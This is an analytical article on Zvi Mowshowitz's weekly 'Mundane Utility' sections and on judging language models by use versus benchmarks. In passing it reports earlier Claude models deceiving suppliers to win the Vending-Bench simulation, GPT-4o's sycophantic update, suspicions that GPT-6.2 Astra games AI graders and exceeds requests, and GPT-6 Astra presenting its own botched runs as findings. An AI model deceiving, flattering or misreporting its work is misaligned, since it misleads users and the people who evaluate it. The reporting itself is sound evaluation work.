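# Judging AI Capabilities by Using the Models: Zvi Mowshowitz's "Mundane Utility" Sections

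## The weekly record of practical uses and failures

Zvi Mowshowitz is a New York writer who has published a weekly roundup of AI news on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, since February 2023. Near the top of each roundup, under the heading "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility," he collects things people have recently managed to do with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Later sections cover new products, jobs, regulation and the danger that advanced AI could kill everyone. Mowshowitz takes that danger seriously and hopes readers will read that far. Readers associate the heading with the advice to judge what AI can do by using it, and to give less weight to test scores and hype.

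Mundane utility is the ordinary practical value people get from AI now. The word "mundane" marks a contrast with catastrophe. In *AI #17*, from June 2023, Mowshowitz feared that American lawmakers were heading for the worst case, "where we stifle mundane utility while not mitigating extinction risks." He is both delighted by what the models do today and alarmed about their successors. He had already used the phrase, without explaining it, in the first roundup, *AI #1*. Microsoft had just restricted its Bing chatbot, Sydney, after it produced threats and declarations of love. Mowshowitz thought that stopping the chatbot from discussing itself would not reduce mundane utility, but that a limit of five messages per chat would hurt people trying to do research.

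### From one heading to two

The full heading appeared at the start of March 2023, over a short, mixed list. Braff & Co advised people planning a business with ChatGPT to ask it for likely costs or market segments, but not for projections. The business professor Ethan Mollick advised editing a draft jointly with the model instead of rewriting the prompt and starting over. Mowshowitz suggested pasting the same preamble before every question, telling the model that it is the world's leading expert and is willing to admit ignorance. He also linked to ResearchGPT, a tool for asking questions about a research paper, and promised to report back if it proved useful.

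Another item was about an "innovation pastor" who earned "up to" $3,000 a week making pitch decks, the slide shows start-ups use to court investors, and who said ChatGPT had halved his turnaround time. Mowshowitz remarked that "up to" is an ancient English term for "less than." The man charged $500 to $1,000 a deck and made two or three a week, so $3,000 was the top of a range that started at $1,000. His income is also a poor measure of what ChatGPT added, since he could have sold some decks without it. The halved turnaround is a better measure, but he is the only source for it.

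Later that month OpenAI released GPT-4, and in *AI #4* Mowshowitz sorted early reports into lists of what the model could and could not do. According to the first list, GPT-4 earned an A on Bryan Caplan's economics midterm, where ChatGPT had earned a D. It also solved a camera problem that had frustrated the camera's owner for years and turned a sketch into a website, though Mowshowitz noted that no one had said the website was good. According to the second, it could not pick out the fifth word of a sentence or win a game in which players add 1 to 10 to a running total until someone reaches 30.

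The two lists overlap. The "can" list includes keeping track of physical objects as someone moves them, and the "can't" list includes keeping track of which mug holds the coffee. Both reports may well be accurate, because each rests on one or two attempts with particular wording, and a model that succeeds some of the time can produce examples for either list.

For a while afterwards, failures and successes shared a heading. In *AI #12*, from May 2023, the "Offer" section included a professor who had a whole class denied their diplomas because ChatGPT had claimed authorship of their papers. It also included a writer who spent hours and paid for two accounts to add a ChatGPT companion to the video game Skyrim, but the companion could not solve the game's first puzzle. By *AI #15*, three weeks later, failures had their own heading, "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility." Mowshowitz's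 examples there included a pharmacist who had tried and failed to get useful work out of ChatGPT, and a programmer whose regular test request GPT-4 had always answered correctly until it began returning invented code. He also included a game theory paper, which found that when GPT-4 played a repeated game in which two players gain by cooperating, it never cooperated again after the other player betrayed it once.

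The failure section held formal studies as well as complaints, but Mowshowitz sometimes faulted the way people used the models. He gives each heading a short gloss in the contents list, and in *AI #15* he glossed the successes as "Quite a lot, actually" and the failures as "Not with that attitude." When the essayist Nassim Taleb went looking for false statements from ChatGPT and found them, Mowshowitz granted that the problem was large and real, but added that looking for false statements was no way to get use out of the system. A couple of months later, in *AI #27*, he blamed the models instead, glossing the failures as "Not reliably or robustly, anyway."

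Both headings were still in use in 2024 and 2025. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), dated November 26, 2026, listed 31 sections, the first of which was "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility," with the gloss "Breakthroughs everywhere." The heading still used the word "mundane," although the issue's introduction reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The issue had no "Don't Offer" section. Bad news about the models appeared under narrower headings, such as one on writing, at which AIs "remain remarkably bad," and one on hacking incidents.

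### Shopping and cooking

An entry from September 2024 shows that the same use of a model can fall under both headings. A user who posts as "near" reported that Anthropic's model Claude was filling an entire Amazon cart, and said they were both excited and concerned. Mowshowitz put this at the end of the successes. He opened the failures with the next message in the thread, in which near said that they were out of money and that Claude had chosen the most expensive option without asking.

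The thread reads partly as a joke, and Mowshowitz put the break between the headings at the punch line. It is evidence only that a person could connect Claude to a shopping site in 2024 and have it choose products. The thread leaves out whether near set a budget or told Claude to confirm before buying, so a reader can't judge how well Claude did the job. Readers would have believed that AI could do the shopping if they saw only the first message, and the opposite if they saw only the second.

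In June 2025 a home cook named Kasey reported that language models were making him ten times better in the kitchen. Mowshowitz saw this as a clear case where professionals get essentially no help and people gain more the less they know at the start. Beginners lack basic information, often without knowing what they are missing, and the model can supply it. Mowshowitz had not felt he had the time or desire to cook, but he would have felt much more confident about trying than before.

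This account of who benefits is plausible, but an older entry fits it only in part. In *AI #15* Mowshowitz quoted a user called Shako, "already an excellent cook," who talked over ingredients with GPT-4 every night. Shako improved and Kasey improved much more, which matches the idea that beginners benefit most. But an excellent cook who improves noticeably is some evidence against "essentially no help." The numbers can't settle the question because nobody had a scale for measuring how much better a dinner was. Shako put the improvement at about 30% in one sentence and 20% or so in the next. These percentages and the tenfold figure mean roughly "somewhat" and "enormously," and comparing the two cooks is even less precise because neither ate the other's food.

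### The argument for direct use

Trying a model may teach a person things that a score or an announcement would not show. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Developers usually present a new frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) with a table of benchmark results. OpenAI did this with GPT-4, reporting its scores on exams written for people and acknowledging that the model had seen a minority of the problems in training.

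The first reason to use models directly is that they may have seen a benchmark's problems in training. *AI #4* includes a report that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems from before 2021 and none out of ten recent ones of similar difficulty. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found a similar break around GPT-4's training cutoff, with problems from before September 5, 2021 easy for it and problems from after September 12 very hard. It is much more likely that GPT-4 had seen the older problems, or close variants of them, in training than that the problems suddenly became harder within a week. Mowshowitz concluded that other benchmarks needed watching for the same contamination. People who test a model on fresh problems from their own work are less exposed to it. Still, it took a small formal comparison of problems from before and after a date to expose the fault,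 because casual use would have turned up a mix of successes and failures with no obvious pattern.

A second reason is that benchmarks mostly count correct answers, while a user also spends time asking and checking. Mowshowitz judged that, given the need to check the answers, none of the uses proposed in the pharmacist's experiments seemed worthwhile, even in principle. A model that often fails can still be worth using. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #15* of often being disappointed by GPT-4, but the effort of an attempt was far smaller than the value of a success. If an attempt takes effort worth *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and is worth *V* when it succeeds, it is worthwhile whenever *pV* is greater than *c*, even if *p* is well below one half. Errors the user misses do further harm, so the rule works best where the user can recognize a bad answer quickly.

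Third, a test may not measure the abilities a given person needs. In *AI #5*, Mowshowitz judged Google's new chatbot, Bard, much less capable than GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model, but often fine for everyday purposes. It had current information, used a calculator without prompting, and helped an eight-year-old boy with homework. Mowshowitz later became more critical. In *AI #12*, after Bard had attributed a magazine article to two wrong philosophers in turn, Mowshowitz called its false statements "really bad," though the product was improving fast. Mowshowitz's summary in *AI #27* was that "Bard still sucks."

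None of this means that use should replace benchmarks. Mowshowitz's own recommendation in *AI #15* was more limited. He admitted that even he, who spent every day on AI, needed to "use the actual tools more" and put more effort into it, and he guessed that the same was true of almost everyone. He was responding to Shako's complaint about clever people who tried a language model once or twice, found it uninteresting and gave up, much as many people around 2000 had failed to take up Google. These people had used the models too little, and seeing a benchmark score might have helped them.

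The stronger version comes from readers and fellow enthusiasts. In *faul sname's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, faul sname described giving coding agents repetitive software maintenance work. faul sname expected the agents to do better, but found that they could not yet take over even the duller parts of the job. A commenter praised such specific tests by individuals, "especially with official benchmarks being so unreliable nowadays." Mowshowitz also worries that benchmarks are unreliable but continues to report them. Mowshowitz's November 2026 contents list has a separate section for benchmarks, two places below the practical uses, and a later heading compares models for people deciding which to use.

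Direct use can also mislead. After ChatGPT got a D on one of his exams, Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would earn As on five of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 got an A about three months later. In *AI #5*, Mowshowitz compared Caplan to someone who meets a talking horse and complains about its accent. The D accurately reflected one model's ability at the time, but Caplan used it to predict the next six years. People who try a model themselves can make the same mistake, perhaps more easily, because a failure they have watched is vivid.

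Users can also come away too impressed. In June 2025 Mowshowitz quoted the writer and programmer Jon Stokes, who had spent about two hours planning a piece of software with Claude, which praised the work throughout. Then, on a whim, Stokes entered one more prompt and got back a devastating critique of the plan as badly over-engineered. Two hours of use had supported the wrong conclusion until he asked a different question. In *AI #4*, Mowshowitz had passed on a related point Michael Nielsen made about GPT-4, that people run into the most false statements where they are not checking for them.

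### Anecdotes without a count

On the blog's "About" page, Mowshowitz explains that he can't fully check facts because he works quickly and verification takes too much effort. He adds that he often makes corrections after posting and may shorten or tidy quotations without marking the changes. His policy is to put a warning on doubtful items and leave out very doubtful ones. In *AI #12*, for example, he labeled a list of recommended apps "highly unverified" and had not tried most of them. *AI #15* opens with a story from the magazine Vice that people had discussed for a day before it turned out to be made up.

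A deeper problem, which better checking would not fix, is a selection effect, meaning that the cases readers see are not typical of all cases. People post about a dinner that turned out wonderfully or a shopping trip that went absurdly wrong, and seldom about the afternoon when a chatbot was mildly helpful. Mowshowitz then picks the items worth a reader's time. Even if every report were true, readers could not tell from the collection how often the models succeed, because nobody has counted the attempts, and one striking success could have come from ten tries or ten thousand.

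Mowshowitz answered the objection about selection in June 2025, in an entry on people who said ChatGPT had caught a doctor's error or sent them to get a symptom examined, in some cases saving a life. He granted that one could call this selection and that in many other cases the chatbot would have been no help, but argued that asking takes little effort. He added that plenty of people would be eager to publicize cases in which it did harm, so if people weren't hearing about them, they were probably rare.

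The first half of that answer is sound when the advice is to see a doctor, since a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary appointment. The second half depends on victims noticing what happened. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassured may never connect the reply with the illness, and so would not post about it. There were, however, some reports of harm from chatbots. Mowshowitz had saved the rising number of people whom AI was driving crazy for the second part of that week's roundup, due the next day.

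## Using many user reports to judge a new model

Mowshowitz reviews major new models in separate posts, where he combines test scores with dozens of user reports about a single model. He explained the method at the start of *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), his review of an Anthropic model. He wrote that a few benchmarks are misleading, but dozens from different sources, read together with the developer's other tests, begin to form a consistent pattern. He added that user reactions require "volume and calibration" because people "draw global conclusions from local data."

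### From benchmarks to a verdict

Mowshowitz starts with what the developer has published. Much of it is in the system card, a long document reporting the developer's tests of a model. He sometimes covers the card in a separate post, such as *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), which he published six days before reviewing what GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

For Opus 4.8, Mowshowitz went through about thirty of Anthropic's benchmark results. On problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 96.7%, compared with 69.3% for Opus 4.7, which was six weeks older. The score rose only from 59.3% to 59.9% on a test of using software tools, and it fell slightly on one test of reading charts. Most results put Opus 4.8 about midway between Opus 4.7 and Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model. *Claude Opus 4.8* gives that overall pattern more weight than any one number.

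A single benchmark can give very different impressions of a model depending on how it is scored. On a set of legal tasks, Opus 4.8 met 89% of the grading criteria on average, but it met every criterion on only 9.6% of the tasks. For comparison, a model with an independent 89% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all 20 about 10% of the time (0.89²⁰). Mowshowitz thought the gap illustrated the problem with using models for actual legal work.

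He next covers benchmarks from outside the company, then the replies to his reaction thread, a public request for impressions of the new model. He quotes the replies under headings such as honesty, laziness and code. To calibrate, a reader of these replies needs to know what people say about every new model. Some call each release terrible and others call it brilliant, whatever its quality, so neither response is much evidence. Under the heading "Haters Gonna Hate," Mowshowitz printed a single reply, which called Opus 4.8 "a bad model, sir" and gave no reason.

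Other replies deserve more weight. Every day for several months, Daniel Johnston had asked the latest Opus model to review two entire codebases. With Opus 4.8, both reviews came back clean for the first time, with no invented errors. That is only one day's result, but Johnston had months of earlier results to compare it with. A user called Will reported that Opus 4.8 had found good issues in designs by Opus 4.7, but added that he had never really asked Opus 4.7 for the same critique. Dominik Lukes said Opus 4.8 had spotted ways to speed up his photo app that a rival had missed, and asked whether that was "chance or a real difference."

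Mowshowitz himself had noticed that Opus 4.8 was faster, but he had not done a coding project since the previous Thursday, so he relied on other people's accounts for coding. He called it the best model available at the time, with some exceptions.

### Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on November 24, 2025, got a much more uniform response. Mowshowitz wrote that no model since GPT-4 had come close to such universal praise. He cut only positive replies to his thread, so the printed ones make the response look slightly worse than it was. The complaints were mild. One user called Opus 4.5 excellent but still preferred an OpenAI model for complex backend coding, and another found it bad at working out who was speaking in a transcript.

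The rule about cuts doesn't correct for who replied in the first place. Discussing a poll on which models people used, Mowshowitz called his Twitter followers "a heavily biased sample" and said the same of his readers. They were Claude fans, especially for coding. People who already like Claude are more likely to try a new version at once and to enjoy it. But many of the same people were presumably following him when earlier Claude models came out, and they hadn't praised those so uniformly. The bias therefore explains the high level of praise better than it explains the increase over earlier models.

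The release also affected his timelines for much more powerful AI. He had lengthened them earlier in 2025 but partly reversed that change after Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3. The *AI 2027* team, which had published a scenario of very rapid AI progress, was waiting for a measurement from METR, an organization that tests what AI systems can do. Mowshowitz found the caution understandable but wrote that "strictly speaking you don't get to do it."

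He is right in principle that someone who expects a measurement to come out high should already have raised their estimate. How far to raise it depends on the strength of the evidence, and the *AI 2027* team could reasonably have thought that programmers' excitement was weak evidence. Waiting a few weeks also does little harm unless a decision depends on the forecast.

In December, METR published an estimate that Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person that long. This was the longest horizon METR had reported, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate supported the direction of Mowshowitz's change of mind, but the interval was too wide to settle how large the change should be. At an 80% success rate, the horizon was only 27 minutes, slightly shorter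 than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Opus 4.5 could sometimes finish much longer tasks, but METR's figures did not show that it was more reliable on short ones.

In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described using early access to the model to rework sqlite-utils, his database tool, over two days. Opus 4.5 did most of the work on changes to 39 files. When his access ran out, he went back to Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and cheaper model, and kept working at the same pace. He still thought Opus 4.5 was clearly excellent, but he couldn't say with confidence that his work had shown a meaningful difference between the two.

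Willison mainly blamed himself for not having hard enough tasks. He used to keep a collection of tasks that frontier models couldn't quite do, but the models solved them one by one. He often advises people to write down the tasks that models fail at and try them again on later models, a tip he credits to Ethan Mollick. This is good advice, because a task that the old model can handle can't show that the new one is better.

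David Spies, who replied to Mowshowitz, had saved a math and coding question that no earlier model had come close to answering. Opus 4.5 answered it in about 30 minutes with a one-sentence hint. But Opus 4.5 failed another reader's programming puzzle, which Gemini 3 Pro had been the first model to solve. A saved task shows clearly whether a model has one narrow ability, so comparing models overall requires a varied collection of tasks.

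Ten months later, in his talk *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), Willison called November 2025 an "inflection point." He credited Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, working with their coding harnesses, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Each model was an incremental improvement, but with its harness it had gone from often making mistakes to being reliable enough for daily use. Many developers realized this only after experimenting over the December holidays. Willison's usual test, a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, did not show this improvement, since both models still drew broken bicycles.

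A two-day trial could easily miss a change of this kind. If one model fails on 10% of tasks and another on 5%, a user who gives each model ten tasks should expect one failure from the first and either one or none from the second. Over 200 tasks each, the user should expect 20 failures from the first and 10 from the second, a difference that anyone who has to fix them will notice. Mowshowitz's many users could together try hundreds of tasks in the first week, and their enthusiasm turned out to be a better guide than Willison's trial. But Willison wrote his later account with hindsight, and it can't separate the effect of the models from the effects of the harnesses or of practice over a holiday.

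### Claude Opus 4.8 and the vending machine

In his verdict on Opus 4.8, Mowshowitz warned readers to choose another model for negotiation and other adversarial tasks. The clearest evidence came from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs in which a model runs a vending machine business. The model must deal with suppliers, set prices and keep the machine stocked.

Opus 4.8 did this badly. *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that the model lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in a version where models compete. It fell for scam suppliers thirty times as much as Opus 4.7 did, and in one run it sent more than $9,000 to a supplier selling a "membership." It also negotiated poorly, charged too much, let the machine run empty and wasted time writing strategy notes.

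Recent Claude models had used deception to win the game. Opus 4.8 did not, and it even paid a supplier who wrongly believed that the bill was already settled. Andon Labs doubted that this honesty explained its loss, because GPT-5.5 had scored much higher without misconduct. Mowshowitz also pointed out that much of the trouble was bad play unrelated to honesty, such as leaving the vending machine empty.

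Someone chatting with Opus 4.8 would be unlikely to discover any of this. Ordinary users want the model to succeed, so they don't try to cheat it as a scam supplier does. A user who asks for negotiating advice sees whether it sounds sensible, but doesn't see the model hold out for a lower price. Users also correct mistakes as they go, while in the simulation an early mistake leaves less money for everything that follows. And few people give several models the same long task, which is how Andon Labs could tell that Opus 4.8 was worse than its predecessor.

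The length of the task may also have mattered because a short chat would never fill the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. Andon Labs had first run Opus 4.8 at "Max," the setting that allows the most reasoning. It did much better at the lower "High" setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs hypothesized that long reasoning fills the context, so the software has to compress earlier text more often and details get lost.

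One user, Amanda Long, wrote that Opus 4.8 was excellent at the "Extra" effort setting and "a mess" at "Max." Mowshowitz suspected that she was right because various benchmark curves pointed the same way. But more reasoning sometimes helped. On a coding benchmark from the publication Every, Opus 4.8 scored 63 out of 100 at extra-high effort and only 42 at high. Two people who disagree about Opus 4.8 may have used it at different settings.

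The users were more informative about what Opus 4.8 was like to work with, but they disagreed sharply. The programmer Steve Yegge had asked it to review a blog post and found it suffocating, because it kept steering him away from anything bold or funny. Theo, a programmer who posts as "t3.gg," reported almost the opposite, finding it easier to steer than other recent Claude models. Mowshowitz had not run into Yegge's problem, and guessed that the model's memory of their earlier conversations was the reason. Another user, Brian Lui, had the problem in incognito mode but not with memory on. If memory explains the difference, a prospective user needs to know which setup each complaint came from, and averaging the reports would hide this.

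Counts of reported errors can also mislead, because a model that points out its own mistakes can look less accurate than one that doesn't. Kohan Ikin was seeing more false statements than before, but wondered whether he noticed them only because Opus 4.8 was honest enough to point them out.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored well on tests, but most of the user feedback Mowshowitz received was negative. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the model had very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It could solve extremely hard problems, but it often failed to work out what the user wanted and tended to do more than it was asked. He still thought it highly useful to people who could arrange their work to require little judgment from the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company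 had more to do to make the new models "nice to work with."

Astra did very well on the benchmarks. It matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and ranked first on GDPx, a set of 206 professional tasks from the research firm SemiAnalysis. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also called it bad at software engineering, so a programmer who chose it for its overall ranking could be disappointed.

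GDPx also has tasks meant to measure alignment, roughly whether a model acts as people intend. Astra scored 37.6% on them, four times the previous best. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the gain to health care and insurance tasks, where Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz thought Astra seemed "pretty misaligned," so he took the result as a sign that the metrics were poor. A model could well ask permission in an insurance task and still ignore what users want in other tasks.

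He also suspected that Astra was very good at producing whatever an AI grader would rate highly. If so, its scores on AI-graded benchmarks would rise more than its usefulness, and users would be right to be less impressed than the scores suggest. But they would have to notice the problem in the finished work, which takes more care than noticing that a model is unpleasant.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the models as "a new standard for professional work." In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, the research group behind the index. None of the models, including Fable 5.2 and Astra, the top two on the index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

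Epoch had introduced the test a month earlier with a round of 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the work against the criteria they would apply to a human employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. The best models at the time, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, which Hong, Burnham and Bye regarded as failure because someone would still have to find and fix the mistakes.

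One of those mistakes looks much like low wisdom. GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too little text, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Hong and colleagues also found that AI did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that need judgment.

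Epoch's results fit Mowshowitz's description of Astra, but they don't support his preference for its rival, Fable 5.2, which also failed to meet the standard. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) had recommended that model for difficult, complex or long tasks. A model can be the best choice for a hard task even if a manager would send its work back. He also expected Fable 5.2 not to be appreciably better than the older Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, so people who tried both on everyday requests would have had little chance of telling which was more capable.

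### Why first impressions can be wrong

In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that anyone can judge a new model at launch. He distrusts benchmarks because developers have strong reasons to do well on them and, he believes, won't release a model without some winning scores to show. He also distrusts quick personal tests. Word puzzles that models once failed have become too easy, and pictures can be hard to score. If one model draws a pelican with its feet on a bicycle's pedals and another adds spokes to the wheels, it isn't clear which picture is better. He trusts real work, and often gives a model a problem that he is also working on himself. This takes time, because only someone who has engaged with the problem can tell whether the model's solution is any good.

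Collecting many reports partly addresses this. Goedecke can try a model only on his own kind of programming, while a reaction thread includes reports from a computational biologist, a lawyer and someone composing game music. These people also work in parallel, so they can do in a week what would take one person months.

But having many users doesn't shorten the time each one needs to learn how to use a model well. Goedecke recalled that the general mood was very negative when GPT-5 came out in 2025, yet three months later its coding version had become his preferred model for agentic coding, in which a model works in a loop with tools. Collecting more first-week opinions of GPT-5 would have made people more confident in a judgment that he came to think was wrong.

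Extra reports also don't cancel out errors that the reporters share. Suppose that each report measures a model's quality with an error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ. The average of *n* reports then has an error of variance σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*], which approaches ρσ² as *n* grows. If the correlation is 0.2, an unlimited number of reports is no better than five independent ones. Users' errors are correlated when they like the same company, read the same early reactions or all use a model in its first week. The same formula applies to benchmarks if developers have trained their models to do well on all of them. Mowshowitz's method is strongest where he combines sources that are likely to be wrong in different ways, as when Long's complaint about "Max" agreed with the benchmark curves.

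Goedecke's most difficult objection is that people may not be able to see progress in models that are more capable than they are. He is not a strong chess player, and would lose to a chess program from the early 1980s. Modern programs have about twice the rating, but he would lose to those as well, so progress would seem to him to have stopped. A thousand players of his strength would report the same thing. Including some grandmasters would help, as long as they could still tell the programs apart.

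After that, people need tests whose results they can check even if they are less skilled than the model. Anyone can have two chess programs play each other and see which wins. Similarly, someone who could not run a vending machine business better than Opus 4.8 can still count the money at the end.

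## What everyday use shows and what it misses

Even a user skilled enough to judge a model's work can judge only the models they have used. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and former director of AI at Tesla, argued that this explains much of the disagreement about what AI can do. Many people had based their opinion on trying the free version of ChatGPT the year before. Others laughed at videos of its voice mode failing simple questions, such as whether to drive or walk to a car wash. Meanwhile, some professionals were paying $200 a month for agents, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, that finished programming work that would normally take days.

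Even people who pay for the best model may not notice recent progress, which Karpathy thought was concentrated in technical work. Willison (2026) quoted his two reasons. First, programming suits reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for good results, because a program either passes its tests or doesn't, while an essay is much harder to score. Second, programming is worth more to business customers, so AI companies put more of their staff on it. A subscriber who mostly asks for recipes and help with letters may see little change from one year to the next, and the models may have improved little for those uses.

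Karpathy was describing his own social media feed, so his account doesn't show how many people belong to each group. It also doesn't explain some disagreements between programmers, such as Yegge and Theo's over Opus 4.8. Technical users can overgeneralize too, since watching Codex reorganize a codebase teaches them little about how well it would write a eulogy.

Willison added the example of ChatGPT's voice mode, which in April 2026 ran on a much older and weaker model, even though people might expect it to be the most advanced version. Its stated knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, was April 2024. Someone who tested ChatGPT by voice that spring was testing a model from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had launched two years earlier, and might not have known unless they asked.

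The problem predates voice mode. In a December 2023 remark that Willison saved, Ethan Mollick said that when he asked his audiences which models they had used, almost everyone had used the free version of ChatGPT and almost no one had used GPT-4. He increasingly thought that most people were unimpressed by AI because OpenAI gave away the worse model. A report that "ChatGPT can't do this" is much more useful if it includes the model's name and the date.

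### Problems that testers and users noticed first

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had checked the update with its usual sets of test questions and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company measured their reactions. Experienced staff had also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check."

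Some of these expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The test scores generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' vague misgivings because the users had responded well. It finished the rollout on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company could see from early use that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

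Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, so good scores in mathematics or coding were no evidence against what the testers had sensed. The choice may still have looked reasonable at the time. According to the newsletter Interconnects, OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release, and a few people's unease is easy to dismiss beside so many good results.

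The A/B test was also a form of direct use, but its results were misleading. People often like agreeable replies, and a flattering answer may cause harm later, when someone acts on it. OpenAI had also started training the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes probably strengthened the shift. It then relied partly on the same kind of rating to judge the new model.

The episode suggests that long, attentive use by people who know what good behavior looks like reveals more than quick ratings by many users. How much weight such testers deserve is less clear, because OpenAI did not report how often they had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. The company promised to block future releases based on these testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

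A few months later, in August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse or inconsistent answers, a decline that the company's own checks had missed. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's technical report, traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or syntax errors into code. The third was a compiler fault that sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word.

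The first of these bugs helps explain how users' reports could be accurate and still conflict. It began on August 5, affecting about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. It spread after a routine change on August 29 and affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Once a message had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too, so one person could have repeated problems while another had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server, but on Google Cloud the bug affected fewer than one request in 250,000.

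McAllister gives several reasons why Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline. They weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic also wasn't running them continuously on the systems that served customers. And its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not sent in as feedback. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the bugs.

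Much the same thing happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had canceled their subscriptions, and that an AI executive at the chip company AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problems to three changes to the product, none of which changed the models. In early March the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. Later that month it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. After the idle period, the software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn, so Claude lost track of why it had done things. In April an instruction to keep answers short made Claude's coding worse.

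Anthropic's employees used Claude Code themselves, but they didn't catch the March bug either. Some were using a different version from the public one, and an unrelated change hid the bug in most sessions even when they tested the public version. Programmers who used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A benchmark run that way would have correctly shown no decline in the models, but the complaints about Claude Code were still justified. Formal tests eventually helped when Anthropic examined the April instruction with a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

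### Telling a real decline from ordinary complaints

Users are sometimes wrong when they say that a model has declined, and Mowshowitz has remarked that some of them always say so. In April 2024, for example, people complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran the same software, and that Anthropic could see no source of drift (quoted in Willison, 2024).

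Clinton may well have been right about Claude 3. People delighted by a new model may notice its faults only after a few weeks, which could feel like a decline. But the 2025 bugs showed that a model's answers can change even when its file doesn't, because the software that runs it can be faulty.

Complaints are a reason for concern only when they rise above their normal level, for example when a forum that usually gets 50 a week gets 200. But the normal level varies, and Anthropic at first found the reports of early March 2026 hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback.

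Detailed complaints are also more useful, because engineers can try to reproduce a problem when a user posts both the request and the faulty answer. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples, along with feedback sent from within the product, allowed it to find the Claude Code problems. In Mowshowitz's experience, one or two people sometimes see a problem more or less at random, but a pattern of complaints almost always has a reason. This is consistent with his remark about the people who always complain, as long as the pattern includes others. Users may still be wrong about the reason. Claude Code's users, for example, could easily have blamed the model.

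### Models the public cannot try

People can't test a model that its developer withholds. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, it already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos, but restricted access to it. Mowshowitz believed Anthropic had judged Mythos acceptable except for its hacking ability. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Opus 4.8 fell exactly on the trend line, while Mythos was an outlier. Someone who carefully tried each public Claude model would have seen steady progress but missed the jump to Mythos.

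Most people could learn about Mythos only from published results and the accounts of those who had access. Anthropic chose which of its results to publish, which is a problem for anyone who distrusts developers' benchmarks. But a person who ignored those results would have wrongly assumed that the best public model was the best in existence.

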